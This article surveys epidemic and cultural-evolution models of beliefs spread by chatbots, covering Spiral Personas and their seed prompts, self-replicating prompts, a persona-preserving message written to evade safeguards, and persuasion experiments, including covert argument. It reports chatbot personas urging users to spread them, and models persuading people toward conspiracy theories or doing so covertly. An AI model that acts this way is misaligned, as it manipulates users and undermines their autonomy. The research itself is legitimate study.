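# Epidemiological models of beliefs spread by AI chatbots

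## Epidemic models, cultural evolution and chatbots

Epidemiological models of belief describe the spread of an idea with the mathematics of infectious disease. The modeller divides a population into people who do not hold the belief, people who hold and spread it, and people who have dropped it, and calculates how fast each group grows or shrinks. Researchers have built such models since the 1950s for rumours, fads and scientific techniques, among other things. Chatbots, which are programs that use a language model to converse with people, are a newer source of beliefs, and it is an open question how much of the older mathematics fits them. The related field of cultural evolution studies how beliefs, skills and customs change as people learn them from one another.

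In a hypothetical case, a woman who sleeps badly asks a chatbot why, and after twenty minutes of conversation she believes the wireless router beside her bed is to blame. She moves it into the hall and tells a friend, who moves his router too. Two of her colleagues also blame their own routers, after each asked the same chatbot a similar question. They have never discussed it with her.

Four people now share a belief, but calling it contagion would require more information. A researcher would need to know what the woman thought about routers beforehand, how long she keeps the belief, how many others she persuades, and how many sleepless people come to blame the router without asking a chatbot. The researcher would also need a threshold for adoption, such as rating the belief more likely true than false, to separate people who hold it from people who have merely heard it. The route also differs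 between the friend, who is a case of person-to-person spread, in which one adopter causes another, and the colleagues, who are a case of shared-source spread, in which many people adopt a belief from one source without contact with each other. Even the friend is a doubtful case, because friends tend to be alike and he may have distrusted household electronics for years. Statisticians call this tendency of friends to be alike homophily, and Carnegie Mellon University's *36-462 Lecture 24* presents it as a rival explanation to contagion.

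### The SIR model

Most modern epidemic models borrow their structure from one that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927, as Hébert-Dufresne, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *One pathogen does not an epidemic make*, recount. It divides a population into susceptible people, who can still catch the disease, infected people, who can pass it on, and recovered people, who can do neither. The initials give the model its name, SIR. Britton (2009), in *Stochastic epidemic models*, sets out the simplest version. Let s, i and r be the fractions of the population in the three groups, so that s + i + r = 1. Then:

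ds/dt = −β s i

di/dt = β s i − γ i

dr/dt = γ i

The product s i appears because a new infection requires a meeting between a susceptible person and an infected one. If people mix at random, the number of such meetings is proportional to the size of each group. The transmission rate, β, is the number of contacts a person has per unit of time multiplied by the chance that a contact passes on the infection. For ideas, *The power of a good idea* (Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, 2005) interprets β as the number of contacts multiplied by the chance of adoption. The recovery rate, γ, is the rate at which infected people leave the infected group, so an infection lasts 1/γ on average.

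The basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects before recovering, when everyone else is still susceptible. The second equation can be rewritten as di/dt = i(βs − γ), so infections grow only while βs exceeds γ. Since s is close to 1 at the start, an outbreak takes off only if R0 is greater than 1.

Suppose that each believer in the router theory raises it with three people a day, convinces one in ten of those still open to it, and keeps this up for ten days on average. Then β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day, and R0 = 3. At first the number of active believers doubles about every three and a half days. Growth slows as believers meet more people who already believe the theory or used to. It stops when only a third of the population is still susceptible, because each believer then convinces 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1 people a day, the same as γ. The number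 of active believers peaks at that point, at about 30% of the population.

How many people will have believed it by the end? Dividing the first equation by the third removes time from the problem and leaves ds/dr = −R0 s. Since nobody is infected once the outbreak is over, the fraction z who ever caught it must satisfy

1 − z = e^(−R0 z)

if the outbreak began with a negligible number of cases. The left side is the share of people who escaped. The right side is the chance of escaping the combined pressure of all those who did not. For R0 = 3 the solution is z ≈ 0.94, so about 94% of the population adopts the belief at some point, although no more than 30% hold it at once.

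If each believer convinces one listener in twenty instead of one in ten, R0 drops to 1.5 and the final size to 58%. Below one in thirty, R0 is less than 1 and the belief dies out. With β = 0.03 and γ = 0.01, the outbreak still reaches 94% but takes ten times as long.

These equations treat the number of people as continuous, which poorly describes an outbreak that begins with one person. Britton therefore treats the early stage as a branching process, a family tree of infections that may die out by chance. In the worked example, a lone believer either gives up the belief before convincing anyone (probability 0.1/0.4, or 1/4) or convinces somebody first (3/4). If q is the chance that the chain of believers she starts dies out, then q = 1/4 + (3/4)q², which gives q = 1/3. A third of such beliefs would therefore vanish early even with an R0 of 3, so a belief's failure to spread is weak evidence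 that it could not have spread.

### From diseases to ideas

People have compared ideas with diseases since at least Roman times, according to the Carnegie Mellon University lecture. Quillette's *why mind viruses are real* (2024) describes how the sociologists Gabriel Tarde and Gustave Le Bon argued in the late nineteenth century that ideas and behaviours spread through society by imitation and repetition, much as infections do. The mathematics of epidemics entered the study of scientific ideas in the 1960s, when Goffman and Newill's *Generalization of Epidemic Theory* (1964) applied it to the growth of research fields. Their main example was psychoanalysis. In a passage that Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues quote, Freud is a host, his writings are a vector comparable to the mosquito in malaria, Jung has acquired resistance, and the physicians of Vienna are innately immune. According to *Knowledge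 epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012), an idea spreads when a scientist reads an "infected" paper, goes through a latency period, and then writes a paper that cites the first and may infect others.

Daley and Kendall (1964), in *Epidemics and Rumours*, answered in the same volume of *Nature*. They accepted the mathematical techniques but warned that even the qualitative results may differ from what the analogy with epidemics suggests. Their own model has three groups that resemble those in epidemic models: ignorants, who have not heard the rumour; spreaders, who are telling it; and stiflers, who know it but have stopped telling it. In an epidemic model, an infected person recovers after a random time, regardless of whom he meets. Rada, Coletti and colleagues (2020), in *The role of multiple repetitions on the size of a rumor*, explain that a spreader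 stops on meeting somebody who already knows the rumour, because it is no longer news.

If x is the share of ignorants and y the share of spreaders, then with that change, in a large population and with a suitable unit of time, the model becomes dx/dt = −xy and dy/dt = (2x − 1)y. At the start x is 1, so the number of spreaders always grows, because there is nobody yet who could make them stop. As Lebensztayn and Rodriguez (2025) point out in *The maximum proportion of spreaders in stochastic rumor models*, a rumour in this model has no threshold, whereas a disease with R0 below 1 fails to spread. The rumour also dies out before reaching everyone, and about 20% of people never hear it. Solving the two equations gives the final-size formula of an SIR epidemic with R0 fixed at 2, and in this basic version the final size does not depend on how talkative people are.

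The woman with the router could stop in either way. She might lose interest on her own, or give up after the third colleague replies that everybody knows that. The chatbot does not stop in either way, since it will answer its thousandth question about routers as readily as its first.

Rada and colleagues also examined what happens if people start spreading a rumour only after hearing it more than once. When two hearings are required, the share who never hear it falls from 20% to about 12%, because people who have heard it only once do not discourage the teller. But another 25% hear it once and never spread it, so the share who ever spread it drops from 80% to about 63%. More people hear the rumour but fewer spread it, so treating the number of people who have seen a claim as the number who believe it can get even the direction of change wrong.

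For decades few researchers fitted such models to data. Bettencourt and colleagues did so for Feynman diagrams, a method of calculation that physicists in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union took up after the Second World War. They counted adopters by going through the main physics journals page by page, because some physicists cited the founding papers without using the diagrams and others used the diagrams without citing anyone. Their SIR fits gave an average R0 of about 7 for the United States, 17 for Japan and 6 for the Soviet Union. The diagrams spread slowly by the standards of disease, with a β of about 0.7 per year in the United States, but R0 was high because hardly anyone who learned the method gave it up.

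The estimates are also imprecise. The best fit for Japan put R0 near 50, three times the average over all the fits, and adoption had not levelled off in any of the three countries when the data ended. For the American data, a model that added an incubation period and a group of sceptics fitted better than plain SIR, with an average error of about 1.5 authors per data point compared with 2.8. Since R0 is this uncertain even for a well-documented idea with named adopters, estimates for beliefs that people picked up in private conversations are unlikely to be precise.

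### Cultural evolution

Epidemic models track how many people adopt an idea, with little detail about its content. The biologist Richard Dawkins focused on the content in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where he proposed the meme, a unit of culture that people copy from one another as organisms copy genes. He considered memes replicators, meaning that people copy them faithfully enough for selection to act on their variants, and he later described religions as "viruses of the mind". The idea became popular, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007), hardly any researchers apart from the memeticists hold that cultural replicators are widespread, and most simply track how the frequency of a belief or practice changes in a population.

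The geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman started that line of work. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024) dates it to two 1973 models in which people acquire traits from their parents, by learning as well as by inheritance, and from other members of the group. *COVID-19 vaccination attitudes and uptake* defines three terms from this tradition: vertical transmission runs from parents to children, oblique transmission from other adults to younger people, and horizontal transmission among friends, peers and relatives of similar age.

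Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues later surveyed biology students along with their parents and friends. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* reports that parents and children resembled each other most in religion (a correlation of 0.57) and less in politics (0.32). These correlations cannot separate teaching from everything else that families share, so they are more an upper bound on vertical transmission than a measure of it.

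A chatbot has no obvious place in this scheme. Oblique transmission is the closest match, since many people learn from the chatbot and it is outside their families, but a chatbot reaches far more people than a village elder could and is available at any hour.

Robert Boyd, an anthropologist, and Peter Richerson, a human ecologist, added psychology to these models from 1978 onwards. In their guided variation, people learn something from others and then adjust it through their own experience. In biased transmission, people copy selectively, preferring whatever is common around them, or following somebody with prestige or somebody like themselves. Both ideas apply fairly easily to chatbots. A user may try moving the router to see whether she sleeps, and she may give the chatbot's answer extra weight because it sounds expert. Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution in populations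 of Large Language Models*, contrast this school, which emphasizes selection, with another that puts more weight on how retelling pushes stories towards certain stable forms, called cultural attractors.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, developers run an enormous body of text through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the words that actually came next receive higher probabilities. The model learns facts this way, along with common mistakes. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it responds helpfully to questions. After that, the weights normally stay fixed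 until the developer releases a new version.

During a conversation, all that changes is the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. It usually contains standing instructions from the developer, the conversation so far and the user's latest message, and sometimes notes from earlier conversations or pages from the web. The model generates its reply one fragment at a time, with some randomness in the choice among likely ones. Two people who ask the same question can therefore get different answers, and someone who has spent an hour building a case against her router gets a reply that depends on that whole hour of text. Perez and colleagues placed a short description of a personality at the top of the prompt and had copies of one model pass stories along. Copies described as creative seemed to vary the stories more than copies described as uncreative, although the weights were identical.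 (The researchers ran only five simulations per condition and call the results preliminary.)

A claim about routers may come from a model's weights, in which case many users will see it, or from the prompt of a single conversation, in which case it may reach only one user. People can also share prompts, including ones that call up the mystical chatbot characters that Adele Lopez named Spiral Personas.

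### What the mathematics takes for granted

To use the SIR equations, researchers have to be able to count the people in each state. A laboratory can test for a virus, but according to Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues there are no easily identified "cultural pathogens", and different people can adopt the same ideology for different reasons. Belief also comes in degrees. If a conversation raises a user's confidence from 40% to 55%, the user counts as a new adopter with a threshold of 50% but not with one of 60%, so every estimate of β depends on the threshold the researcher chooses.

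The equations also assume that contact between people causes new cases. *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (2018) lists further conditions for the final-size formula, including that each transmission reaches a randomly chosen member of the population and that everyone is equally susceptible. Peter Dodds points out that the SIR model and the early models of ideas also assume that each contact acts independently of the ones before it. A chatbot fits these assumptions poorly because it talks to millions of people at once, and those people need never meet. One could fit the SIR equations to a rising count of router believers and get a plausible R0, but it would be meaningless if they had all got the belief by asking the chatbot.

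Epidemic models also require that what spreads stays much the same, so that a single β can describe it. Goffman and Newill's infected papers met this condition, since a printed article reads the same to everyone. A chatbot tailors its words to each user, and *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (Chung, Chaddha and colleagues, 2026) notes that such personal targeting has become cheap. The developer can also change the chatbot overnight, by rewriting its standing instructions or replacing the model, and β then changes abruptly for all its users at once. Diseases have no counterpart to this, because a virus mutates in one host and the new variant has to spread from there.

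Lastly, hosts in the model do not choose whether to catch or pass on an infection. Bettencourt and colleagues considered choice the most important difference between ideas and diseases, because people usually benefit from new ideas and seek them out. People often decide whether to pass an idea on, too. Chung and colleagues object that SIR models describe how something spreads but often leave out why. With chatbots, this omission also affects the estimated transmission rate, because the user opens the conversation, picks the subject and can press for the answer she half expects. A rate measured among people who went looking for an explanation may not hold for people who never asked.

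## What is transmitted: beliefs, prompts and personas

Ideas have no pathogen to test for, so researchers have to decide what to count, and for an idea that comes from a chatbot they can count at least four things. A proposition, such as the claim that routers ruin sleep, spreads when another person comes to believe it. A text spreads when somebody copies it, whether or not they believe it. A persona, a character with a recognisable voice and concerns that a language model can write as, spreads when it appears in another conversation. A behaviour, such as moving the router into the hall, spreads when another person does the same, even if they don't believe the claim. These counts can rise or fall independently, and much of the disagreement about whether chatbot beliefs are contagious comes from people counting different things.

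### The Spiral Personas

All four appear together in Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Lopez was investigating reports of people who lost touch with reality after long conversations with chatbots, and read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, most of them on Reddit, by hand to rule out sabotage by an AI assistant. Far more often than psychosis, Lopez found users who had become attached to a chatbot character that claimed to have awakened, wrote about spirals, recursion and consciousness, and encouraged the user to awaken others. Most of these Spiral Personas began in ChatGPT while it ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and users often carried them over to other companies' chatbots. In the discussion below the post, Lopez reported 115 recorded cases, not all of them involving delusions, and guessed, with little confidence, that there were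 2,000 to 10,000 in total.

Lopez describes a typical case month by month, while warning that the timing varies and the order is partly a narrative convenience. In April 2025 a user, sometimes with a long-dormant Reddit account, reports having awakened an AI. In May the user introduces the persona to several forums, usually with a long manifesto written by the chatbot. The user now calls the pair a "dyad", and the user's earlier interests disappear from the account. In June the pair begin a project, which may be a new forum, a treatise, a campaign for AI rights or a set of prompts for others to use. By July some users have stopped writing anything themselves and only relay messages between personas. Many lose interest in August, around the time OpenAI briefly withdrew GPT-4o. Others had stopped earlier, most often because the chatbot told them something too blatantly false to accept.

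Seeds and spores are the two kinds of text that spread most. A seed is a prompt that users post online for others to paste into a chatbot to call up a persona of this type. Most seeds evoke the desired character, often in odd pseudocode (text laid out like a computer program), and resemble jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model around its developer's restrictions. A spore is a fuller record of a particular persona, which lets a user restore it in a new conversation or a different model. Most users make spores for themselves, but a few distribute them widely.

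Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT after its move to GPT-5, and about half the time they produced the expected kind of persona. Lopez judged the results subjectively, however, and did not compare them with the effects of other mystical text. Two readers also ran informal trials. One gave two models the output of a program that strings New Age phrases together, and both replied in a similar mystical style. Word-by-word scrambles of two esoteric books had no such effect on any model that reader tried. The other reader wrote a new seed in the style of Lopez's examples. It worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only when it included an instruction not to respond until the model could "see". These are hobbyists' experiments, but they suggest that a seed needs certain elements to work, and that those elements need not come from an earlier persona.

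Lopez also tested how much meaning survives in the strings of emoji and alchemical symbols that some personas' messages contain. Lopez gave one such message to several models, telling them only that it was meant for an AI. Three returned loosely similar translations about minds and hearts that nobody should confine. Kimi K2 produced something closer to advice on using machines without losing one's imagination, and Claude Sonnet 4 found no meaning in the message. Lopez concluded that some meaning gets across, but with poor fidelity. In another exchange, the messages switched to base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, so the users who pasted them back and forth were probably copying text they could not read, without adopting any belief it expressed.

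The search cannot show how common or how contagious the personas are, because it only found people who post in public, and posting is one of the behaviours being studied. If nineteen out of twenty Spiral Personas never led anyone to post, a search of Reddit would find only the twentieth, and urging users to spread the word would look like a universal trait. Lopez also found few full transcripts, so it is often unclear whether the user or the model introduced a theme. When a reader questioned the claim that most cases were clearly parasitic, Lopez agreed that it may have been too strong and revised the post.

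Even with better data, researchers could miscalculate R by failing to compare like with like, seeds with seeds or personas with personas. Suppose 1,000 people see a seed, 100 of them paste it into a chatbot and 50 get a Spiral Persona. The non-profit CivAI found that about 30% of the personas it tracked led to some kind of project, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026). At that rate, the 50 personas lead to 15 projects. If one of the 15 users posts a new seed, the first seed has produced one other, and R is 1. A researcher who counted the 50 personas as the seed's offspring would report an R of 50.

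### Is the persona the thing that replicates?

Lopez treated the persona as the agent and the language model as the material it runs on. In *Persona Parasitology* (2026), Raymond Douglas argues instead that the replicator is a pattern of information that can live in both people and models, much as a virus can live in several kinds of host. On this account, the persona is a symptom of that pattern and, like the user it influences, is not itself what replicates.

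If Douglas is right, a persona's apparent intentions are a poor guide to the pattern's effects. One variant of a seed might call up a scheming persona bent on recruitment, and another a gentle persona that wants friendship and dreads the end of each conversation. If users copy the gentle variant more often, it will become more common, and it may also take up more of their time and do them more harm, even though its messages are sincere. Douglas applies the same reasoning to expressions of suffering, which could spread because they move people to act, whether or not anything suffers. Douglas thinks people should stay careful even when a persona seems kind, but does not think this reasoning entitles them to ignore its arguments.

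The argument and Douglas's predictions about which variants will become more harmful both depend on selection. Seeds have to vary, copies have to inherit the differences, and the differences have to affect how often people copy them. One commenter objected that nothing here reproduces, since a model's behaviour comes from its training, and copying the weights to another computer introduces no errors for selection to act on. That is a good reason not to treat the models as evolving parasites, but it applies less to the texts, which people copy and edit.

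*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the developer's safeguards. The user pasted the message into several conversations and revised it repeatedly, keeping the versions that seemed to work. No one else was involved, so the text multiplied without spreading from person to person. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues let language models exchange messages only with themselves or one another. Prompts evolved that cause whichever model receives them to produce a similar prompt, which shows that a text can replicate without persuading anyone.

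Among people, though, somebody has to decide to copy the text. A commenter on Lopez's post, nostalgebraist, argued that an account of what spreads has to explain that decision, and that the most likely explanation is what users believe. Someone who thinks a conscious being is trapped in a chatbot and needs help will naturally post its messages, much as Christians distribute Bibles because they believe what is in them. Another commenter replied that copying is worth studying without the details of the beliefs, since claims of sentience help a persona spread whether or not they are true. But that argument still depends on a view of which claims motivate people. On nostalgebraist's account, the belief leads users to post the text, which brings out the persona in somebody else's chatbot, where it may convince a new user. A model that tracks only the belief, the posting, the text or the persona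 will miss the step where transmission fails.

### The same content without copying

The personas could also resemble one another because many people were talking to the same model. Lopez noticed that users were often upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts and accused them of theft, and took this as evidence that the themes had arisen independently in most cases. Users also seemed to Lopez to be absorbed in their own AI and to take little interest in anyone else's. Many of the forums they founded had about ten subscribers, and only the founder posted. If a belief spread from person to person, there would normally be more signs of people listening to one another. Lopez remained undecided about whether the phenomenon spreads by copying.

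A commenter on Douglas's post was more definite, arguing that training had rewarded GPT-4o for vaguely spiritual talk that certain users enjoyed, and that the spores and the messages between AIs were superficial. The commenter's main evidence was that new cases seemed to stop appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone. TechRepublic likewise reports that posts fell sharply after OpenAI retired the model for good in February 2026, although about half the accounts that Lopez first recorded were still active. Both can be true, since existing believers can remain active when few new ones are appearing. But newer models can still produce similar behaviour under some conditions, so GPT-4o cannot be the whole explanation.

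Similar themes appear in Anthropic's models. Lopez thought that the "spiritual bliss" state towards which Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tend was an instance of the same phenomenon. John David Pressman, who had been collecting odd model outputs for years, pointed out in the discussion of Lopez's post that models had repeatedly returned to recursion, the void and their own awareness well before 2025.

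One of Lopez's readers suggested a comparison with prions, which Douglas also found apt. A prion is a misfolded protein that causes other proteins to misfold on contact. It passes on hardly any information, because the other proteins could already fold that way. A seed may likewise trigger behavior the model was already disposed to. Seeds could still be contagious, as prions were in the mad cow disease epidemic, which spread through cattle feed. But most human prion disease arises with no known exposure, and an epidemiological model of Spiral Personas would need to allow for spontaneous cases too.

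### Attractors and the telephone game

In the 1980s, the anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed an "epidemiology of representations", which would explain why some ideas are widespread by tracing how they pass from mind to mind. A virus copies itself fairly accurately and mutates now and then, but people who hear a story rebuild it from what they understood and remember. Sperber therefore took alteration to be the normal result of communication and exact copying to be a special case. If most people alter a story in the same direction, their versions converge, even if they started far apart. Later researchers developed this idea into the theory of cultural attractors.

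If ideas spread as memes that people copy faithfully, the last version in a chain of retellings depends on the first, but if attractors are strong, the starting point stops mattering. Psychologists have tested these predictions since the 1930s with transmission chains, in which each participant passes a text to the next, as in the game of telephone.

Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield ran transmission chains with a language model in 2023. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) reports that these chains showed human-like biases, including gender stereotypes and a preference for negative, social and threatening material. It also cites work by Chuang and colleagues in which language models favoured factual information more than people do, so retelling by a language model need not make a story more lurid.

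For their own experiment, Perez and colleagues took 20 texts written by people and passed each along chains of 50 steps, with the same model at every step. They used six models and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. At each step they scored the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and then fitted a straight line to the scores at the two ends of the chains:

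x_end = I + s · x_start

The slope s measures how much of the difference between starting scores remains at the end of a chain. If s is 1 and the intercept I is 0, the chain preserves the score. If s is 0, every chain ends at the same score. If s is between −1 and 1, and each new chain starts from the last one's final score, the scores converge to I/(1 − s), which the researchers call the position of the attractor. The attractor's strength is 1 − s.

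For example, on a positivity scale from −1 to 1, the invented values I = 0.4 and s = 0.2 put the attractor at 0.5 with a strength of 0.8. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 ends at 0.3, and a cheerful one that starts at 1 ends at 0.6, so the gap between them shrinks from 1.5 to 0.3. If the pull were equal at all 50 steps, each retelling would preserve about 97% of the gap. A single retelling would therefore look like a faithful copy, and more than 90% of the gap would remain after three.

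The fitted lines implied an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. Attraction was strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. It was also stronger for toxicity, which quickly fell to almost nothing, than for the other three properties. The attractor's position varied from model to model. These results suggest that copying and attraction may both help spread Spiral Personas, at different stages. A user who pastes a seed copies it exactly, but the long, open-ended conversation that follows is more like the instruction to continue, which gave the model the most room to drift towards themes it tends to produce.

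The experiment supports this only indirectly. Two equally cheerful texts can have nothing else in common, so an attractor for positivity is weak evidence for an attractor for spirals. A straight line also allows only one resting point, but the positivity scores of the two Llama models settled into two clusters. The models, which include GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are now several generations old, so the measured positions and strengths are mainly of historical interest.

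### Sydney in later models

A persona can also pass from one model to another through what people write about it. In early 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, codenamed Sydney, became notorious for sending users emotional and sometimes hostile messages. Microsoft suppressed the persona within weeks, but by then journalists, bloggers and users had published many of its messages, which ended up in the training data of later models.

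For *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) had 12 models write fables with and without a prompt to be Sydney. Each model wrote under three conditions, with no system prompt, with Bing's leaked original system prompt, and with the single sentence "You are Sydney". The fables were about pairs of animals and had a hidden meaning, often about humans and AI. Combining the models and conditions with six topics and 21 animal pairs gave 4,536 texts, about six million words in all.

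The one-sentence instruction is the most informative of the three because it contains nothing about the character except a name, so any resemblance to Sydney must come from the model's weights. The researchers point to one such trait, the original Sydney's habit of repeating nearly identical phrases in parallel. They attribute the habit to badly chosen settings in Microsoft's system, but it reappears in a fable that Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote as Sydney without those settings. The newer model most likely learned it from Sydney's published messages.

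But that is a single passage, and many models often use parallel phrases. Milička and Bednářová published the corpus for others to analyse and did not measure how closely the new Sydneys resemble the old one. The corpus could be used to test whether text about Sydney affects a model's style, because it includes GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 as well as models trained after Sydney became famous. If the name alone changes the style of the later models much more than that of the two older ones, that text is probably the reason.

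The corpus also shows that models make many of the same choices without any persona to copy. Older models tended to call all the little animals "Pip". When a story featured an octopus, the models tended to cast it as the AI, and sometimes named it Loom. If a hundred parents had posted these stories online, a researcher might have concluded that the name Pip was spreading from parent to parent.

### Telling copying from independent generation

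Shared wording is therefore weaker evidence of copying than it would be among human authors. One of Lopez's readers had asked most major models since GPT-3.5 for the best sentence they could write, and kept getting sentences about abandoned lighthouses and disillusioned mapmakers. The strength of the evidence depends on how often a phrase turns up without copying. Suppose a word appears in 60% of personas that came from a seed and in 30% of those that did not. Finding it only doubles the odds that a persona came from a seed. If a string of a dozen arbitrary symbols appears in 60% of the first group and in one in 10,000 of the second, finding it multiplies the odds by 6,000.

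The word "ache" could be a useful marker. Lopez saw it in many personas' messages, usually describing the lack of memory between conversations, while Pressman had never seen it used that way in years of collecting. It may have spread through seeds, or it may be a quirk of GPT-4o. To find out, someone would have to count how often the model used it with people who had never seen a Spiral Persona.

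The order of events can rule out copying more easily than it can prove it, because a copy has to come after its original. But the date of a Reddit post shows only when a user went public, and the persona may have appeared weeks earlier. A change to the model can also produce a wave of cases that looks like an outbreak, which is one explanation for the surge in the spring of 2025. Dated chat logs would help by showing whether a user pasted in a seed before the persona appeared.

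Cases with no possible exposure are the most useful and the hardest to find. According to TechRepublic, Lopez induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ends in August 2024, before the first wave of Spiral Personas. The model cannot have learned the behaviour from their posts, but it could still have learned it from older, similar material. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on Lopez's original post, traced parts of the pattern to Sydney and to earlier experiments in which chatbots talked to each other. He predicted that the parts would recombine if developers removed Spiral material from training data. The prompt may also have supplied some of the themes.

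An experiment could separate these influences by giving a seed, an equally long mystical text of unrelated origin and a neutral text to models trained before and after 2025. If the seed produced a persona in 50% of conversations, the unrelated mystical text in 45% and the neutral text in 1%, nearly any mystical opening would work about as well, and tracing the descent of particular seeds would explain little. If the unrelated text produced a persona in only 5%, the effect would depend mostly on the seed's wording, and it would make sense to estimate a separate transmission rate for each variant.

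## How often a chatbot changes a user's belief

When a chatbot spreads a belief, the contacts that count towards β are conversations in which the subject comes up. Researchers therefore have to estimate both exposure (how many users discuss the subject and how often) and the chance that a user adopts the belief in each conversation. Political scientists divide persuasion similarly. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) follows John Zaller in separating a "receive" step, in which a message reaches someone, from an "accept" step, in which that person comes to agree with it.

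Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of users ask a chatbot about bad sleep in a given month, that routers come up in a tenth of those conversations, and that a fifth of the people who read about routers come to believe the claim. Then one user in 5,000 adopts the belief each month, or 20,000 people if the chatbot has 100 million users. Because the belief spreads from a shared source, the monthly figure does not rise as the number of believers grows, whereas early in an SIR outbreak it would. Persuasion experiments can help estimate the fraction of readers who come to believe the claim, but they are much less useful for estimating the other two numbers.

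### What the experiments measured

In most of the experiments, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it, and rate it again. A control group chats about something unrelated, because ratings can change just from being asked twice. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, the control participants talked about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats versus dogs.

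*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) is probably the largest study. According to Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed several hundred political issues with 19 language models, and their views moved about 10 points relative to the control group. A conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message, depending on the model. Models that put more facts in their answers were more persuasive, while tailoring the answers to a participant's attitudes and demographics made little difference. The small effect of tailoring weakens the objection that a single β is unsuitable because a chatbot words its case differently for every user.

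Voters moved less when the subject was a presidential candidate. Shortly before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, a team led by Hause Lin randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates. The newsletter *When AI Persuades* reports samples of over 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. The conversations lasted roughly six minutes, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. The news site Brewminate reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris and Harris supporters just over two towards Trump, while Canadians and Poles moved about ten. The shift was 10 to 14 points in a smaller American experiment on legalizing psychedelics, presumably because most Americans had settled their view of Trump long before and had thought less about psychedelics.

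In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. They left out a control group because earlier experiments of this type had found essentially no change among people who chatted about something else. In the first of four experiments, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief started at about 55 on average. It rose by 13.6 points among those who heard the case for the theory and fell by 12.1 among those who heard the case against. The ordinary GPT-4o produced similar shifts, 11.9 points up and 12.9 down.

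The change in belief depended a good deal on the model and its instructions. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the increase in belief dropped to about 4.6 points, while the decrease stayed near 11. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. An epidemic model would have to count that as recovery, since β cannot be negative. The gap between the two directions was also about twice as wide for the theory that the September 11 attacks were an inside job as for a cover-up at Area 51. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with campaign advertisements in experiments on 19,145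 people. Together, the models outperformed the advertisements, but their persuasiveness also varied, with the Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. An adoption rate measured on one model may therefore be badly wrong for another.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three experiments concerned British policy issues, with conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes and a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The AI systems moved people 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. Ordinary people hired online moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition 8.3. After two four-hour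 sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had outperformed them, the debaters reached 9.7, but this improvement could have been due to chance.

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at the debaters' length and speed. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people changed their beliefs. The restriction changed both length and speed, so it does not isolate the effect of the number of claims, but both results fit the earlier finding about answers dense with facts.

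The 4.7 points for ordinary people is about the closest these experiments come to measuring person-to-person persuasion, but the persuaders and participants were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, so the chatbots' threefold advantage over strangers may not hold over acquaintances.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

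In all of these experiments, the chatbot's only job was to persuade. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a tax form or poor sleep encounters a claim only in passing, if at all. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that came closer to this situation, with 3,160 people randomly assigned to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used the same kind of chatbot without the modification. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

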